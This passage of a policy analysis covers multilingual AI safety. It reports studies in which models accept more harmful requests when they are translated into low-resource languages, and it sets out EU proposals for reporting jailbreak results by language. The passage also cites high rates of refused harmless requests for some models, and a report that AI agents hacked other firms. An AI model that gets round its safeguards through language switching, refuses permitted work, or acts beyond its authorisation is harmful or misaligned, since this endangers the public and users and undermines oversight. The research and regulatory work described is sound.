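Safety fixes to an open model may also not last, because anyone can train it further, for example to improve its Latvian. Even harmless training data can change the model's safeguards. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports opposite effects in two very small models. After this kind of training, Gemma 3 1B accepted far more harmful requests in every language tested except Irish, while Qwen3 0.6B accepted fewer in every language except Chinese. Anyone who adapts a model to a small language therefore has to test its safety again.

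### Whether stronger models close the gap on their own

All these remedies act after a model has learned its languages, which Lucas and colleagues argue is too late. They report that in low-resource languages, the "reward models" that score answers in reinforcement learning pick the better of two answers only 49–50% of the time, no better than chance. The main model then has nothing useful to learn from. They want developers to build safety into the first stage of training, with affected communities helping to define what counts as harm.

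The jump in harmful output that Lucas and colleagues report, from 1% in English to 35%, comes from tests of GPT-4 that Shen and colleagues described in a paper posted in January 2024. That comparison did not include English, and the 1% is for nine other languages, including Chinese and Russian. The rates that Shen and colleagues list for individual low-resource languages average 30%, not 35%. Lucas and colleagues also cite the study for a claim about GPT-5, which did not exist at the time. They do say that the figures need independent replication.

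The argument about reward models is stronger, but it doesn't cover the preference training that worked in Latvian, which needs no separate reward model. Lucas and colleagues' own experiment is also evidence against it. When they gave filters extra training on English dialects, the average gap in accuracy almost disappeared, although the filters still missed more harmful content in six of the dialects. Training after the first stage can evidently do a lot when the model already knows the language. The claim that such training isn't enough is more plausible for languages such as Kamba than for Latvian.

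A more optimistic view is that improving models' language skills will also improve their safeguards. *All Languages Matter* (2023) gave early support to this view. It found that Llama 2's chat version was less safe than a rival, Vicuna, in English but safer in other languages, which it attributes to a stronger underlying model. The released versions of Llama 3.1 fit this pattern. In tests by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, the 8B version accepted 34.6% of harmful requests in Latvian, compared with 5.6% for the 70B version.

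Results from October 2026 show that size alone is not enough to close the safety gap. Neuwinger and colleagues gave leading open models 200 harmful requests in English, then translations of them in dozens of languages.

| Model | Harmful accepted, English | Harmful accepted, translated (average) | Harmless refused (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
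| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

The large Apertus did worse than the small one on translated requests. Olmo accepted no harmful requests in English but had the highest acceptance rate in translation. Lucas and colleagues see this as the danger of trusting scale, because developers who test in English will believe they have solved the problem. The gap is not inevitable, since Qwen3.5 accepted almost no harmful requests in any language and refused few harmless ones. On a second set of requests, it again accepted almost no harmful ones but refused 17% of the harmless ones.

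The averages can hide a bad result in a single language. Yong and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, which in an earlier test had an average harmlessness score of 69 out of 100 across ten languages but only 18 in Bengali. The table includes Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS but no flagship commercial system from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the results do not establish how those systems respond to dangerous requests in Latvian.

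Research offers limited help in filling that gap because most of it is about English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main language-technology conferences. In 2024, 118 safety papers dealt only with English and 35 covered any other language. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies, of which only 11 proposed a remedy. In 2025, Yong and colleagues also checked developers' published reports on 24 top-ranked models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and testing in more than one.

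## Requiring developers to report results by language

Few developers publish safety results in more than one language, so a buyer or regulator usually can't tell how a model behaves in Latvian. Kanepajs and his co-authors want the EU to make developers report safety results by language. They had trouble finding out which languages their five test models supported, and the descriptions often covered a product such as ChatGPT instead of the model behind it.

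### What developers would report

The proposal would require two reports, one on a model's ability in each of the 24 official EU languages and the other on its vulnerability to jailbreaks in all natural languages. Only developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the AI Act's class for the most capable models, would have to file them. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). By August 2024, only a handful of models had passed that threshold.

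The list of languages for reporting ability is short because it reflects the EU's obligations to its own citizens, who have 24 official languages. The list for jailbreak results isn't limited to those languages, because someone misusing a model can choose any language.

Kanepajs and colleagues ask for disclosure first because there is no authoritative set of tests on which to base legal minimum scores. They argue that published results would be useful immediately, because customers could compare models in their own language and developers would have a reason to compete on smaller languages. They point out that EU rules on disclosing emissions came before stricter limits on carbon allowances. Minimum scores could follow in the same way once the tests improve, and the EU could extend the ability report to its more than 60 national and regional languages.

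Disclosure alone would not make the figures comparable, because developers could count refusals differently, as the two research teams that tested GPT-4o probably did. A regulator would have to prescribe at least the kind of requests to test and the rule for counting a refusal, but the proposal does not cover test standards. It also does not cover how much to publish, which a regulator would have to decide because people could use jailbreak results by language to choose which language to try.

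### Who would enforce the duty

Under the proposal, the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would administer the requirement. Its Regulation and Compliance Unit would demand the reports and pursue developers who failed to file them. Its AI Safety Unit would provide testing expertise, and a panel of independent scientists would advise on what was feasible.

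Kanepajs and colleagues also want outside auditors to test the models with more than "black-box" access, which only lets an auditor send requests and read the answers. They draw on work by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argue that auditors can mount stronger attacks if they can inspect a model's internals, and can trace a fault to its source if they can also see its training data and methods.

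Deeper access would be especially useful for checking safety across languages, because nobody can test a model with requests in every language. An auditor with access to a model's internal representations could check whether it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as clearly in Maltese as in English. Ivanova did this kind of check for Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. With training records, an auditor could also see whether the developer had included any Maltese in safety training.

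### Objections to the proposal

The most obvious objection is cost. Kanepajs and colleagues expect the benefits to exceed the costs substantially but admit that nobody has done a detailed analysis. They add that the duty would fall on only the largest models and would at first require transparency, not a particular score. The chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice for these models wrote, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered.

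At the 2024 study's rate of about half a cent per answer, putting 100 harmful requests to one model in each of 7,000 languages would cost about $4,000. Paying people costs more than running the tests. For tests of dangerous knowledge, the Frontier Model Forum calls for experts who are native speakers and trained in a field such as biology or chemistry, and notes that they are scarce.

A harder objection is that nobody can test all 7,000 languages and their mixtures. Kanepajs and colleagues concede this, which undermines their call for results in all languages. Sampling helps only a little. If safeguards failed in 5% of languages, or about 350, a random sample of 60 would still miss every failure about one time in 20 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). A developer whose safeguards held in all 60 would have good evidence that failures were uncommon, but one failing language is enough for someone to misuse the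 model. Since a jailbreak is useful only if the model's answer is usable, a sensible regulator would concentrate on languages that models handle well.

Kanepajs and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of "checkbox compliance", in which developers file reports without making their models safer, and regulators' limited capacity to enforce the requirement. They don't directly address either problem. Outside auditors would make empty reports easier to spot, and limiting the requirement to a few companies would reduce the regulator's workload. But someone at the AI Office would still have to understand results in dozens of languages.

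### Whether EU law already requires equal treatment

The legal argument rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds including language (Article 21) and requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity (Article 22). The preamble to the AI Act calls for AI to be developed in accordance with the Charter. Kanepajs and colleagues conclude that models falling short of basic safety standards in some languages "could potentially lead to violations of Article 21".

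That argument is hard to use against a company such as OpenAI or Google. Under Article 51, the Charter applies to EU institutions and bodies, and to member states only when they are implementing EU law. A preamble does not create duties by itself either. A Latvian speaker who gets worse answers from a chatbot therefore can't win a case just by citing Article 21.

The Court of Justice of the EU has allowed some claims between private parties. In *Egenberger* (2018), it held that a job applicant could rely on Article 21's ban on religious discrimination in a claim against a church employer. But an EU directive on equal treatment at work covered that dispute, and no equivalent directive forbids companies from serving speakers of one language worse than speakers of another. EU law does forbid ethnic discrimination in the supply of goods and services, and a claimant might argue that language is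 a proxy for ethnicity, though the 2024 paper doesn't make that argument.

The Charter still binds the Commission when the AI Office enforces the AI Act, and it would bind a Latvian agency that used a chatbot to carry out EU rules. Courts also interpret EU legislation in light of the Charter.

The AI Act applies more directly to developers. It requires those with systemic-risk models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it defines to include harm to fundamental rights. But the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The fairness argument fits this definition badly, because clumsy Latvian is a lack of capability. A jailbreak that uses Latvian to get weapons advice from a leading model fits well, so the security argument gives a regulator firmer legal grounds than the Charter does for demanding results by language.

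### What the EU has required so far

Kanepajs and colleagues hoped to introduce the reports through the consultations on the AI Act's code of practice. The safety and security commitments in the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) do not require providers to test or report by language. The European Commission explains that these commitments apply only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

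| What the 2024 paper asks for | Closest commitment in the Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|
| Ability results in 24 languages | None |
| Jailbreak results in all natural languages | Test safeguards against jailbreaking, with no languages specified |
| Outside auditors with deep access | Independent evaluators with access to model internals where appropriate, with some exceptions |
| Results that customers can compare | Published summaries, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

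The AI Office could still read a language requirement into the existing text. Developers who sign the code must test their models at least as skillfully as the people likely to misuse them would. Anyone can use a free translation tool, so a developer who tests safeguards only in English arguably falls short of that standard. The code also requires signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

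Without an explicit duty, however, a careful developer can end up with more to explain than a careless one. Signatories must give the AI Office all test results relevant to understanding a systemic risk, so a developer that tests its safeguards in Maltese and finds a serious weakness has to report it, while one that never runs the test has nothing to report.

Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the AI Act's obligations whether or not they sign. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement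 Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm WSGR. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office used these powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Questions about languages could come under safety, but there is no report that the AI Office asked any.

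More urgent cases may also keep languages low on the AI Office's agenda. In October, Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies even in such cases, so a developer is unlikely to be fined soon for not testing its safeguards in Maltese.

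### What developers and governments do voluntarily

Developers have moved closer to the 2024 proposal than the law has. In its July 2026 brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends dividing languages into tiers. Developers would test ability fully in high-priority languages and at a basic level in others, and set a minimum standard of safety for languages with little data. For jailbreaks, it recommends covering more languages, for the same reason Kanepajs and colleagues gave. The brief doesn't cite their paper, and the similarity is not evidence that they influenced it.

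The Forum also recommends reporting results by language, type of harm and method of attack instead of combining them into one score, and recording how often graders disagree. It wants developers to test the model separately from the finished product, because a failure in Latvian could come from the model's training or from a filter added later. Both recommendations would improve the 2024 proposal, which does not specify a format.

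For these risks, the Forum wants developers to measure whether the model breaks its own rules and also whether it helps someone do more than they could with other resources in their language, which the 2024 test could not show. The Forum also warns that translators and translation software could leak dangerous test questions, so it favours publishing methods and overall results while keeping the questions private. That would partly solve the problem of showing misusers which language to exploit, provided that the public results did not identify the weakest one.

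All this is advice from an industry association to its members, and the AI Office can't fine anyone for ignoring it. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for tests in under-represented languages, but they aren't law either.

Governments have also begun testing models across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by Singapore's AI safety institute and counterparts from Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the EU. They translated more than 6,000 requests from English into nine languages and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on them. The requests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking.

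Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, though all were within about 10–15% of the English results. The gap appeared in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with little data. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five areas. In this study, unlike the 2024 one, people checked the automatic grading in each language. Vij and colleagues conclude that human oversight remains necessary, and the Forum notes that people and the automatic grader disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu.

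The exercise shows that public bodies can share the work of multilingual testing, with each contributing its own speakers. The published results do not identify which model did better, so they don't give customers the information Kanepajs and colleagues want them to have. French was the only official EU language tested besides English, so there were no results for Latvian, Irish or Maltese. Vij and colleagues also caution that they used one test run per language and few human graders.

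*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, by Aidan Peppin and colleagues at the AI developer Cohere, recommends that policymakers "encourage", rather than require, developers to report which languages each model supports and how well it performs in them. The proposal covers all models, not just the largest, but it has no enforcement body and does not ask developers to report jailbreak results by language. Peppin and colleagues suggest that others could instead review published reports to see which languages have safeguards, as Yong and colleagues have since done. Encouragement is easier to introduce than a legal duty, and a company that sells models has reasons to prefer it. But Yong and colleagues found so little reporting on multilingual safety that developers seem unlikely to disclose much unless they have to.

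Peppin and colleagues also identify a problem with relying on developers' lists of supported languages. Mistral claims to support only a handful, yet people use its models in many others. If developers had to test only the languages they claim to support, they could avoid testing Latvian by leaving it off the list. The 2024 proposal prevents this by using a fixed list of 24 languages.

### Public preferences and public money

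Kanepajs and colleagues also want the AI Office to find out which abilities people value and which risks worry them, using surveys, online assemblies and citizens' juries, in which a small group hears evidence before giving its view. They favour adding juries because ordinary surveys are poor at establishing how much risk is acceptable in a technology that few respondents understand. They don't explain what the AI Office should do if groups disagree.

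They also want governments to pay for datasets in small languages, shared benchmarks, and computing time for research on multilingual jailbreaks. They argue that anyone can reuse public data without using it up, so a company that pays for a Latvian dataset gets only part of the benefit. Peppin and colleagues also ask for public support for datasets, research and computing, but put more emphasis on regions outside Europe where computing is scarce.

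Better tools could also save governments money. The EU spends about €1 billion a year producing documents in its 24 languages. Kanepajs and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable translation could make civil servants 20–30% more efficient, but the estimate comes from a LinkedIn post, so it is weak support for a budget request.

TildeOpen, which Tilde released in September 2025, shows what public support can achieve. In June 2024, before the paper by Kanepajs and colleagues appeared, Tilde announced that it had won 2 million hours of processor time on LUMI, a European public supercomputer. They calculate what this was worth by multiplying the time in seconds by the processors' top speed:

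7.2 × 10^9 seconds × 3.83 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

That is about the computing used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, though the real figure would be lower because processors rarely run at top speed. TildeOpen's grammar scores suggest that the money improved what is available in smaller languages. But the award was for building a model, whereas Kanepajs and colleagues wanted the EU to devote supercomputer time to defending models against multilingual jailbreaks.

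Even at top speed, the awarded computing time would allow just over a quarter of the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A model of this size would normally fall outside the reporting duty that Kanepajs and colleagues propose, even though it was built for the languages they want to protect. Governments could cover such models by funding them only if they are tested for safety in each supported language.
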